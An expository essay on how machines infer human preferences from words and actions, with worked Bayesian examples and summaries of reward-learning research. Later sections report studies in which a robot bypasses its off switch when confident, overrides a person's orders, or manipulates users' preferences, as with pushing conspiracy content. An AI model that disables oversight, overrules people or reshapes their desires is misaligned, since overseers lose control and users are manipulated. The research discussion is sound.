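In practice, the machine can treat a statement as one more observation, with its own error model. This is a rule that gives the probability of each thing Pam might say, given what she wants. Write $R$ for her reward function, $p$ for the planner behind her actions, $a$ for the actions and $s$ for the statement. Then

$$P(R, p \mid a, s) \;\propto\; P(R, p)\; P(a \mid R, p)\; P(s \mid R).$$

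The right-hand side is the product of the prior, the probability of her actions, and the probability of her words. This is the same calculation as before with one more factor.

After the person chose coffee three times, and with habit as a possible explanation, the machine assigned "prefers coffee" a probability of 0.58. The second column of the table divides the probability among the four combinations of preference and way of choosing, and the two rows in which the person prefers coffee add up to 0.58.

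Now somebody asks her, and she says that she prefers tea. Suppose that such reports are right 90 per cent of the time. The probability that she would say this is then 0.9 if she prefers tea and 0.1 if she prefers coffee.

| What she prefers and how she chooses | After three coffees | Chance that she says "tea" | Product | After she says "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, habit | 0.415 | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.095 |
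| Coffee, Boltzmann rule | 0.162 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Tea, habit | 0.415 | 0.9 | 0.373 | 0.852 |
| Tea, Boltzmann rule | 0.008 | 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The products add up to 0.438, and dividing each one by this total gives the last column. The probability that she prefers coffee has fallen from 0.58 to about 0.13.

Pam's statement also raised the probability that she acts from habit from about 0.83 to 0.95, although she said nothing about habit. Someone who prefers tea and follows the Boltzmann rule would hardly ever take three coffees in a row, so if Pam prefers tea, habit is almost the only explanation left for her choices. The machine has therefore used her statement to revise its model of her behaviour as well as its estimate of what she wants. If she had said that she preferred coffee, the probability of habit would have fallen to 0.74.

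A machine that drew separate conclusions from her actions and her words and then averaged them would miss this. It would give "prefers coffee" a probability of 0.10 from her words alone, and averaging that with the 0.58 from her actions gives 0.34. Averaging also wouldn't update the probability that she acts from habit. How much her words count depends on what else could explain her actions. A machine that had never considered habit would have started from 0.95, and after hearing her it would still give coffee a probability of 0.69.

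Information about Pam's habits could also be used against her. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day and tries to get the user to watch all of it. Some features of each video match what the user enjoys, and others, such as cliffhangers, exploit her weaknesses. A system with information about both her preferences and her weaknesses got her to finish about 77 per cent of its videos and left her worse off than if she had done something else. A system that picked the video she would like best got her to finish 46 per cent and left her better off. They conclude that machines should, if possible, learn people's values directly instead of first learning their biases and then inferring their values from behaviour. This is a reason to ask people what they value, but a machine that combines their answers with their behaviour will still learn about their biases.

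People rarely state what they want as plainly as "I prefer tea". *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as the error model. In a simulated maze, a robot helps a human reach one of four coloured gems, and the human may say something like "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" For each gem, the program works out the best plan and identifies the robot's part in it. GPT-3 then estimates how probable the sentence would be as a request for those actions.

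The sentence doesn't name a gem, but it makes some gems much more likely than others, and the later moves remove most of the remaining doubt. Given both instructions and actions, the program identified the right gem sooner and with less uncertainty than from actions alone. Its conclusions correlated at 0.96 with those of people who watched the same scenes. But the researchers wrote the instructions to fit the goals, so none of the instructions were false.

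### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general method for building error models. They treat everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options. The set is explicit when she compares two routes, but often it is implicit. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that she prefers it to stop rather than do whatever it was about to do.

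Only the robot's behaviour has a reward in this scheme. Sentences and switches don't, so the recipe needs a *grounding function*, written $\psi$, which translates each option into something the robot might do. Switching it off translates into standing still for the rest of the task, and leaving it alone translates into finishing its plan. The Boltzmann rule then applies as it did to Pam's two pots:

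$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $c$ is the option she chose and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set she chose from. The set matters even when the options are sentences. Suppose she tells a robot "Do not go into the water". The robot could obey by never moving, but if she had wanted that, she would probably have said "Stay where you are". That sentence was also in the set, so her not choosing it is evidence that she wants the robot to go somewhere.

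Pam's statement fits the recipe too. Her options are "I prefer tea" and "I prefer coffee", which translate into the machine bringing her tea or coffee. If the drink she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0, a $\beta$ of 2.2 makes her right 90 per cent of the time. Her pouring had a $\beta$ of 1, so the machine treats her as more reliable when she states a preference than when she pours. The formula also makes her more accurate about strong preferences. With a difference of 2 instead of 1, she would be right nearly 99 per cent of the time. This is more plausible than a fixed 90 per cent, since few people are mistaken about a drink they strongly dislike.

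On this account, "I prefer tea" is a way of getting tea, like pressing a button on a vending machine. Whether Pam knows her desire by thinking about the tea, by an inner scanner or by making up her mind affects the formula only through $\beta$. This is convenient if the machine only has to fetch a drink. But people also speak to be kind, to impress someone or to end a conversation, and a grounding function that maps their sentences to drinks leaves out these purposes.

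To combine several pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, and each piece $i$ can have its own $\beta_i$:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid R, \beta_i)$$

How a person chooses to give feedback can also be evidence. If someone rushes to switch a robot off when she could have said "a bit to the left", the robot was probably about to do something terrible.

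Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an implicit set is risky, because the robot may be wrong about what the options were. If Pam never noticed the teapot, she wasn't choosing coffee over tea. The sets can also be too large to compute with, because when someone demonstrates a task, the set contains every way she could have done it. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid this problem by comparing her demonstration only with behaviour the machine has already observed.

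### What each kind of feedback reveals

Ratings fit the recipe less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes rating as choosing a number for a piece of behaviour, and maps every number to that same behaviour. The Boltzmann rule alone would then make a 2 and a 9 equally likely, so another rule is needed to connect the score to the reward.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving each kind of feedback its own error model. It uses the Boltzmann rule for demonstrations and for comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. For ratings, it assumes that the person forms a rough impression of how good the behaviour was and turns it into a score using a series of cut-off points. These can be unevenly spaced, so moving from 3 to 4 may take a larger improvement than moving from 4 to 5. For stops, it assumes that the person becomes more likely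 to intervene as the machine's mistakes accumulate. A neural network then estimates one reward function from all four kinds of feedback.

In a small simulated grid with a goal and some bad squares, each kind of feedback left its own gaps:

| Feedback | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The rewards along the route taken | Most of the grid away from that route |
| Comparisons | Something about most of the grid | Which squares are goals and which are just on the way to one |
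| Ratings | Where the goal is | The rewards of the squares around it |
| Stops | Which areas to avoid | What to do instead |

A program that learns from comparisons can mistake means for ends, which is why one stayed at the top of a ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Baur and colleagues combined all four kinds of feedback, which closed most of these gaps and brought the estimate close to the true reward function.

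They also measured how well a machine performed when it acted on the estimates, on a scale where 0 is acting at random and 100 is roughly the best possible. In three grids, combining the feedback in one inference scored between 95 and 100. Estimating a reward function from each kind of feedback separately and averaging the results scored 94 in one grid but only 55 and 47 in the others. Averaging the separate estimates is the same mistake as averaging 0.10 and 0.58 for Pam.

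More kinds of feedback weren't always better. In a simulated moon landing, demonstrations alone scored 116 and all four kinds together scored 94. With a fixed total amount of feedback in the grids, using one informative kind often worked better than combining several.

Baur and colleagues tested what happens when an error model is wrong by making one kind of feedback worse than the machine assumed, for instance by making the simulated person choose more erratically. In the two grids for which they give the main results, the combination kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when the faulty feedback was comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38 to 50 per cent when it was demonstrations. Trusting a person's actions too much therefore did more harm than trusting her judgements too much. This is probably because a demonstration contains many actions, and the machine multiplies in an overconfident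 probability for each one.

All the feedback in the study came from simulated people, and none of it was in sentences. Ratings come closest to statements, but a person giving a rating judges behaviour she has just seen. She doesn't have to describe what she wants in general, which people did poorly in prompts and questionnaires.

### Errors that words and actions share

Multiplying the probabilities of an action and a statement is correct only if, once we know what the person wants, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. This condition fails for Sam, who ate the wasabi thinking it was avocado. If someone had asked her beforehand, she would have said she wanted it, and the same false belief would have caused both errors.

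Suppose a person's choice and her statement are each right 90 per cent of the time, and both point to coffee. Suppose also that the machine initially gave coffee a probability of 0.5. If the errors are independent, both sources will be right 81 per cent of the time and both wrong 1 per cent, so the probability that she prefers coffee is 0.81/0.82, or nearly 0.99. If the errors always occur together, the second source adds no information and the probability is 0.90. A machine that wrongly assumed independence would therefore calculate a 1 in 82 chance of being wrong when the actual chance was 1 in 10.

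Repeating a question can produce the same overconfidence. If Pam says three times that she prefers tea, and the machine treats the answers as independent, it multiplies the odds in favour of tea by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. But if she is wrong about herself, she will probably be wrong in the same way each time.

Agreement between a person's words and actions therefore doesn't show that she wants what they indicate. A better check is how she reacts when she gets it, as Sam did when she swallowed the wasabi. If her words and actions both change as soon as she learns some fact, that also suggests that one false belief had been producing both.

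### Questions, manners and tactics

People's answers depend on how somebody asks. If Jim says "Coffee, as usual?", Pam may say yes even if she prefers tea, because it is easier than explaining. Perhaps 95 per cent of coffee-lovers and 70 per cent of tea-lovers would say yes to this question. If the odds were even beforehand, her yes would raise the probability that she prefers coffee only to 0.58, whereas an answer that was right 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 0.90. The error model therefore has to include the question as well as the reply.

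Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the problem for comparisons between two options, $X$ and $Y$:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{chooses } X)}{P(\text{chooses } Y)} = \eta + \beta\,\big(R(X) - R(Y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the effect of a default, a familiar format or the order of the options. The parameter $\beta$ reflects how much attention the person gives to the difference that matters, and it can vary from one comparison to the next. If people split evenly between two chatbot answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that hardly anyone notices. Xing proves that we can't generally tell from choices alone which explanation is right.

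The effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but A's merits are hard to see. Out of every 100 people, 52 choose A over B, 52 choose A over C, and 73 choose B over C. Each majority prefers the better option, but B wins 121 votes in all and A only 104, so the usual method of fitting a reward function ranks B first. Xing found more inconsistency of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models, than chance would explain.

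Asking again with the options reversed exposes an order effect, because the reversal changes the sign of $\eta$ but not the difference in reward. If $\eta$ comes only from order, averaging the log odds from the two orderings removes it. Xing also found that response times contain information about how far apart two options are. But reordering does not help people notice an error that they lack the time or knowledge to check.

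Manners are harder to correct for. If a host asks Erna whether she would like the last apple, she will say no whether she wants it or not. Because her answer is about equally probable either way, the host learns almost nothing from it, however honest she usually is. People can also answer tactically. Suppose an office thermostat averages everyone's requests, and Jim has asked for 18 degrees. Pam wants 22, so she asks for 26. If Jim then goes home and the machine treats Pam's request as what she wants, it will heat the room to 26.

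A person whose answers change with who is listening, or with what the listener will do about them, may be answering politely or tactically. Erna would say yes if she were asked in private and there were plenty of apples. A machine that can't vary the circumstances should at least give less weight to answers that were polite or advantageous to give.

### Different topics, different reliability

The same person can be more reliable about which drink she wants than about her ambitions, and the 90 per cent in the coffee example was for statements about drinks. Suppose Jim says that he wants to be chief executive, and statements like that are right only 60 per cent of the time. A machine that starts at even odds should then move to a probability of 0.60. If it used Pam's figure, it would move to 0.90.

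In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) found a version of this problem with robots. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to people. With a single $\beta$ for the whole demonstration, the robot would mistake her carelessness about people for a preference. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own reliability. Their robot keeps what it has learned about the laptop and discards what it inferred about distance from people. It then asks her to compare two movements that differ in that distance, and tells her what to pay attention to.

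In simulations with few questions, starting from these corrected beliefs did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard method of choosing questions. In a study with real users, the corrected starting point and the explanations each helped, and combining them helped more. Telling someone which feature to attend to also shapes her answer. This is useful if the feature matters to her, but it could make her seem to care about something she would otherwise have ignored.

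If a person's statements match her later choices well on some topics and badly on others, that suggests one figure is covering too much. When there isn't enough data to separate the topics, it is safer to guess low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that overestimating $\beta$ does much more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes a mistake, her true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever $\beta$ the machine assumes. If she makes one, the true reward function becomes exponentially less likely as the assumed $\beta$ rises. For instance, if Pam prefers tea, her three coffees have probability 0.019 when the machine assumes a $\beta$ of 1, but 0.0017 when it assumes 2.

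### A desire nobody listed

The calculation divides all the probability among the candidates on the list. If Pam goes to the kitchen for the walk and doesn't care what she drinks, a machine whose only candidates are "Pam prefers coffee" and "Pam prefers tea" will still favour one of them, and may give it a very high probability.

If every candidate makes the evidence improbable, the list may be missing an explanation. Without habit on the list, three coffees followed by "I prefer tea" had a probability of only 0.03, compared with 0.18 for three coffees followed by "I prefer coffee". Adding habit raises the first probability to 0.26. Merker and colleagues mention earlier methods in which a robot checks how well its candidates explain a person's behaviour and flags whatever they can't account for.

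But a low probability shows only that something is missing, and Pam can say what it is. If she answers "Neither, I just like the walk", her sentence has a probability of zero under both candidates, and the calculation can't continue until somebody adds a new candidate. A machine that can only score her answer as "coffee" or "tea" will discard the explanation it was missing. Her words can add to the list of candidates, which watching her choose coffee another hundred times probably never would.

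### Measuring how reliable a report is

Ghosal and colleagues estimate $\beta$ separately for each kind of feedback. In a calibration phase, they give a person a known reward function, such as a score for each colour of square, and ask her to demonstrate, compare or stop behaviour according to it. They then choose the $\beta$ that makes her responses most probable. In simulations with four such reward functions and five responses to each, the machine did almost as well with the estimated $\beta$ as with the true one. The estimates also helped when people's errors were systematic instead of random.

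Ghosal and colleagues also found that the best kind of feedback to ask for depends on $\beta$. When a person is very erratic, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even if she is equally erratic at both. Jeon and colleagues had found demonstrations most informative early on and comparisons later. Brown and colleagues add that two pieces of feedback should share a $\beta$ only if they are of the same type and come from the same source, such as two comparisons by one person.

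Calibration works because the researchers know the right answer. For statements about desires, it doesn't test the hardest part, which is finding out what one wants. A woman who knows that blue squares are worth 5 points can show only how well she expresses a goal. Katherine might pass such a test perfectly and still be wrong about whether she wants a second child.

The alternative is to estimate reliability from Pam's own desires, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose that on 82 per cent of mornings, the drink she says she wants is the one she pours. If her words are right with probability $w$, her pouring is right with probability $b$, and the errors are independent, the two agree with probability

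$$wb + (1-w)(1-b).$$

This rate of agreement is 0.82 if her words and her pouring are each right 90 per cent of the time. It is also 0.82 if one is always right and the other is right 82 per cent of the time. To tell these cases apart, the machine needs a standard to check both against, and using either her words or her pouring as that standard assumes that it is accurate, which is what the machine is trying to find out.

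It helps to add a third source of evidence. Suppose we also record whether Pam finishes the drink she poured or leaves it and fetches the other, and count the drink she finishes as evidence of what she wanted. Suppose too that her words agree with her pouring on 77 per cent of mornings and with the drink she finishes on 86 per cent, while her pouring agrees with the drink she finishes on 74 per cent. If the three sources err independently, only two sets of accuracy rates fit these figures. In one, her words match what she wants 95 per cent of the time, her pouring 80 per cent and the drink she finishes 90 per cent. In the other, the rates are 5, 20 and 10 per cent, so she usually says, pours and finishes the opposite of what she wants. The second set is implausible, but the data fit both equally well, so we need a normative assumption to rule it out.

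## Acting when the person's word and the inference disagree

After Pam has had three coffees and said "I prefer tea", the machine assigns a probability of 0.13 to her preferring coffee. It must still decide whether to bring tea, bring coffee, ask again or let her pour her own drink. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and on whether her word should count for more than the evidence it provides.

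### A game in which only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a robot learns less from watching someone quietly make her own coffee than it would if she explained the steps, showed it where the spare coffee is, and let it ask what the button with the steam symbol does. They add that a robot shouldn't simply adopt the desires it infers. People's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee, but that shouldn't make the robot want coffee for itself.

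Their alternative is an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot each choose actions and see what the other does. Both receive the reward given by the person's reward function, but only she knows that function, and the robot starts with a prior over the possibilities. She therefore gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although neither is rewarded directly for doing so.

In one of their examples, the person makes two items of stationery, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.52 and a paperclip at 0.48. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that knows she is teaching can work out that she values the two about equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her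 action works much like a statement, since its main purpose is to inform the robot.

The rule that only the person sees the reward function assumes a much stronger first-person authority than most philosophers defend, because it makes her knowledge of what she wants perfect by definition. She can still make mistakes in acting on that knowledge. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call her a "full information agent" and use this property to solve the game much faster, while relaxing the assumption that she acts rationally. The assumption of perfect knowledge would not hold for Katherine until she knew whether she wanted a second child.

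The assumption also doesn't settle which to trust when a person's words and actions conflict. Armstrong points out in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that nothing in the game favours what a person says over what she does. Someone who knew exactly what she wanted, said so and pursued it would never give the machine conflicting evidence. When the evidence does conflict, the machine's model of the person's errors determines whether it treats her words or her actions as the mistake.

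### What a question is worth

Before Pam said anything, the machine gave coffee a probability of 0.58, so serving coffee without asking would have been right 58 per cent of the time. Suppose it asks first, and her answers are right 90 per cent of the time. If she says "coffee", the probability rises to 0.93 and the machine should bring coffee. If she says "tea", it falls to 0.13 and the machine should bring tea. The machine follows her answer in both cases, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, asking raises the expected value by 0.32. Asking is therefore worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than about 0.32 on the same scale.

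With two options and equally bad mistakes, the general rule is

$$\text{value of asking} = \max(0,\; r - p),$$

where $r$ is how often her answers are right and $p$ is the probability of the machine's best guess. If $p$ is higher than $r$, the machine will do the same thing whatever she says, so her answer is worth nothing to it. This happens to the machine that had never considered habit. It started at 0.95, and "I prefer tea" would lower that only to 0.69, so it would serve coffee anyway and had no reason to ask. Its confidence came from a gap in its list of explanations, and the calculation gave no sign of the gap.

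Whether the machine should ask also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If giving coffee to someone who wants tea did five times as much harm as the opposite mistake, the machine should ask even when the probability that Pam wants coffee is 0.95, because the answer "tea" would change what it served. The machine can also reuse her answer. If her preference is stable and the machine learns nothing else, asking once raises the expected number of right drinks over 200 mornings from 116 to 180. Asking again every morning would add much less and would soon annoy her.

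### Leaving the off switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use similar reasoning to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan that is worth $U$ to her, but it doesn't know $U$. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the switch, or turn itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait, in which case she lets it proceed with probability $\pi(U)$. The gain from waiting is

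$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

If the person always decides correctly whether to stop a plan, a robot that is trying to serve her loses nothing by giving her the chance, because she stops only the plans that are bad for her.

Suppose the machine plans to brew coffee, which is worth 1 to Pam if she prefers coffee and −1 if she doesn't, while stopping is worth 0. If the machine gives a probability of 0.58 that she prefers coffee, going ahead is worth 0.16 on average. Waiting for Pam to stop it or let it go on is worth 0.58 if she never makes a mistake and 0.48 if she is right 90 per cent of the time. In the second case waiting gains 0.32, the same as asking her, because her choice to stop the machine or let it go on answers the question. If the probability is 0.95 and Pam is still right 90 per cent of the time, the machine does better by ignoring the switch,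 because going ahead is worth 0.90 and waiting only 0.85.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a robot whose uncertainty about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly she becomes more willing to let the plan proceed as its real value rises, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions depend closely on what is good for her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overrode it at random. A robot that is certain of $U$ has $\sigma = 0$, so it bypasses the switch if she is even slightly unreliable.

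Sometimes a machine is right not to defer to the person. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, nobody would want it to offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler has little idea. With most adults and most decisions, the right action is less clear and the person knows more about it.

*The Off-Switch Game* leaves out what the person says beforehand. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates her preferences, and the robot uses that message to estimate her utilities before deciding whether to defer. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is still uncertain about her utilities after her message. A machine whose learning method returns a single best estimate, with no measure of uncertainty, does not meet this condition.

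A designer might therefore make the machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it defer more but also makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also warn that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs elsewhere and then deciding. This is a serious limitation here, because a machine that has watched Pam for a year has another source. As it learns, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer.

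### People who are still finding out

All of this assumes that the person knows what she wants, an assumption that Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). In the standard bandit problem, a gambler must find the best of several slot machines ("bandits") by playing them. In the assistive version, the person requests an option each round, and the robot can either follow the request or substitute another option. She then experiences the reward, but the robot sees only her requests, so it has to infer what she likes while she is still learning this herself.

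The researchers simulated people choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of either 0 or 1, with a fixed probability that the person had to discover. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

| How the person learns | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.1 | −4.0 |
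| Repeats whatever just paid, and otherwise switches | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Requests each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gives extra credit to options that might turn out well | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Learns almost as well as anyone could | −0.7 | −1.5 |

When the machine assumed that people already knew what they liked, its help was worse than no help for every type but one. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and a machine can also get stuck with this mistake for ever. Suppose Pam's first cup of oolong was badly brewed, so she goes back to coffee. A machine that brings whatever she has requested most will keep bringing coffee, and neither of them will find out that she would have preferred oolong.

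In a version where the robot could either act or let the person act, it developed a more useful routine. It first tried the options evenly so that she could experience them, then let her choose, and finally settled on the option she seemed to favour. When the simulated person already knew her taste, the robot skipped the trying-out stage. For Pam, that stage would mean several mornings of drinks she hadn't asked for, and unlike the simulated people, she might mind. She could instead be told about the oolong, or offered a sip, and still have her coffee.

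The person who repeats whatever was just rewarded chooses badly on her own, because she abandons good options after one disappointment. But her next request always shows whether she liked the last thing she got. With help, she fell 3.5 points short of the best possible total, close to the 3.2-point shortfall of the best learner without help. This suggests that an honest reaction to each drink may help the machine more than a sensible strategy for choosing drinks.

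*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the model to people who avoid risk, and reports that a robot that accounts for this tendency can eliminate the "bias". That is an improvement only if the person's caution is an error. If she simply dislikes uncertainty, the robot has replaced her preference with its own standard of rationality.

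### Overruling an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that take orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot follows every order, while the other estimates her reward function from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best under that estimate.

They prove that if the robot's model of her is correct, making the best possible use of her orders never does worse on average than obeying them, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. Combining many orders reduces the effect of her mistakes, much as averaging repeated measurements reduces error. If someone has sensibly ordered coffee on thirty mornings and then, half asleep, orders soup, the earlier orders are good evidence that she has made a slip. Over time, the robot comes to follow only the orders that are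 best for her. It eventually gains most from overruling erratic people, although it takes longest to learn what they want.

The result reverses if the model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, a coffee machine's model might assume that reward either rises or falls steadily with the strength of the coffee. On that assumption, everyone should order either the strongest coffee or the weakest, so the machine will treat every order for medium as a mistake. In the simulations of Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. It is therefore safer to include too many features in the model than too few.

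Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect a missing feature. The robot obeys its first several orders, ten in their experiment, and finds the reward function that best explains each one on its own. If the model is adequate, the order she gave should nearly always be the best action under that reward function. If it often isn't, as would happen whenever somebody asked the coffee machine for medium, the model is probably missing a feature and the robot should go on obeying. In their simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

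This test works for a robot that fits her orders without a prior. If the robot uses the full Bayesian calculation, a strong prior can also make it disagree with her first order, so disagreement is harder to interpret. The simulated people made random errors but always knew their own reward functions, so the test wouldn't detect someone who is systematically wrong about what she wants. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

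### Deferring to someone who is wrong

In all these models, Pam's word matters only because it helps the machine get her the right drink. If the machine knew better than she did which drink was right, it would have no reason to listen to her. Many people would still feel wronged if they asked for tea and a machine gave them coffee, even if they enjoyed it.

Talia Mae Bettcher's *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009) argues that trans politics should start from the principle that trans people have first-person authority over their own gender. According to Transgender Map's profile *Talia Mae Bettcher*, she bases this authority on ethics rather than on the person being especially likely to be right. On this view, a person who says what her attitudes are certifies them publicly and takes responsibility for them. Someone who announces them for her takes over her role, however good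 his evidence is.

If "I want tea" works in this way, the machine can doubt Pam's statement and still owe it respect. It has to treat her as the one who speaks for her desires, for instance by not telling Jim that she really wants coffee, but it doesn't have to raise its probability for tea to 1.

Critics think this asks too much. *Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* objects that if the authority were purely ethical, we would have an unqualified duty never to reject what a person says about herself, and if it were based on knowledge, we would have to treat people as unrealistically reliable. It proposes a weaker version, on which a person has a right to recognition when she can defend her statement against objections. *First-Person Authority over Gender* (2026) argues that the authority is ethical, is also a matter of knowledge, and partly concerns what makes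 the statement true, but isn't absolute. For desires, the claim about truth fits best where a person settles what she wants by making up her mind, as Moran describes, and poorly where she has misread an old desire, as Daniel did with his cats.

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Groll gives a different reason to defer. Suppose a competent patient refuses an operation. Her doctor might leave her alone because forcing it on her would distress her so much that it did more harm than good. Groll thinks this misunderstands what the doctor owes her. Her decision is supposed to settle what happens, even if the doctor is right that the operation would be better for her, and not just be weighed as one more fact about what is good for her.

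An assistance game cannot accommodate this idea, because the machine chooses its actions only to maximise expected reward. A programmer could add a reward for following the person's instructions, but a large enough benefit from disobeying them would outweigh it. To respect her will in Groll's sense, the machine would need a limit on what it may do to her without her agreement, whatever its estimates imply. The limit would cover only decisions that are hers to make, so it would apply to what goes in Pam's cup but not to the temperature of an office she shares with Jim.

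### Requests to be held to a plan

Respecting a person's wishes is harder when they conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Whichever instruction the assistant follows, it disobeys the other.

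The assistant shouldn't automatically follow Alice's latest instruction, because she gave the first one because she expected to give the second. If it drops the rule as soon as she asks, it ignores the only thing she originally asked of it. Like Beth, who walked the long way round to avoid the doughnuts, Alice foresaw her temptation, but she relied on the assistant, rather than a different route, to guard against it.

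She may also have changed her mind, perhaps because her doctor has told her that the diet is unnecessary. To check, the assistant can ask what she would like for dinner next Friday, seven days from now. If she wants the burger tonight and the salad next week, this looks like temptation. If she wants burgers on both nights, she has more likely changed her mind. This test is based on the hyperbolic discounting that Evans and colleagues used to model temptation. Suppose a burger is worth 10 to Alice when she eats it, and a salad is worth 15 a day later, when she feels better for it. If a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its value, the burger is worth 10 to her tonight and the salad 7.5. For next Friday's dinner, the burger is worth 1.25 and the salad 1.67, so she would choose the burger tonight but the salad next week.

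This test can fail too, because people sometimes make virtuous plans that they never meant to keep. It is safer for Alice to say in advance how she can cancel her rule. She might tell the assistant to wait an hour before placing an order, or to let her drop the diet only if she confirms it the next morning. A short delay is enough for many impulses to pass, and it doesn't bind her to a decision she made last year.

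*Learning (meta-)preferences* generalises this idea. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences or decisions, such as a wish not to procrastinate or not to act from prejudice. Armstrong suggests that a machine should count something as a bias only if the person would, at some level, agree to call it one. The normative assumption then comes from her views instead of the programmer's.

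Armstrong's examples show that it is hard to apply a person's meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences. Someone might want her choice between two desserts not to depend on a third that she doesn't take. But she might also choose the second-largest slice of cake so as not to look greedy, and that choice depends on the largest slice. She would probably decide that her manners were fine and her general principle was too simple. She may also want to stop procrastinating, but not at the expense of her imagination. Armstrong lets meta-preferences override other preferences by default, but admits that it isn't clear how to weigh them. He also warns that a machine can influence which meta-preferences people endorse by choosing which questions to ask.

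### Guesses that come true

A machine that acts on a guess can change the desire it was guessing about. Suppose it wrongly concludes that Pam prefers coffee and brings her one every morning. After a few months she may have acquired the taste, or she may get a headache without it. Her behaviour now fits the guess, and she may sincerely say that she prefers coffee.

Carroll and colleagues represent this with a reward function that changes as the person changes. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories breaks even after two steps and is ahead by 100 after three. A system that scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps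 ahead, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate him.

One might try to prevent this by scoring outcomes by what he wanted at the start. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to recover. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

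Judging the system by what the person wants at the end is worse still, because the system then gets full credit for satisfying any desire it produces. Alice's assistant could soothe her worries about her health until she was happy with fast food, and she would be truly satisfied. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because a misleading headline can win a click now even if it makes the reader trust the site less later.

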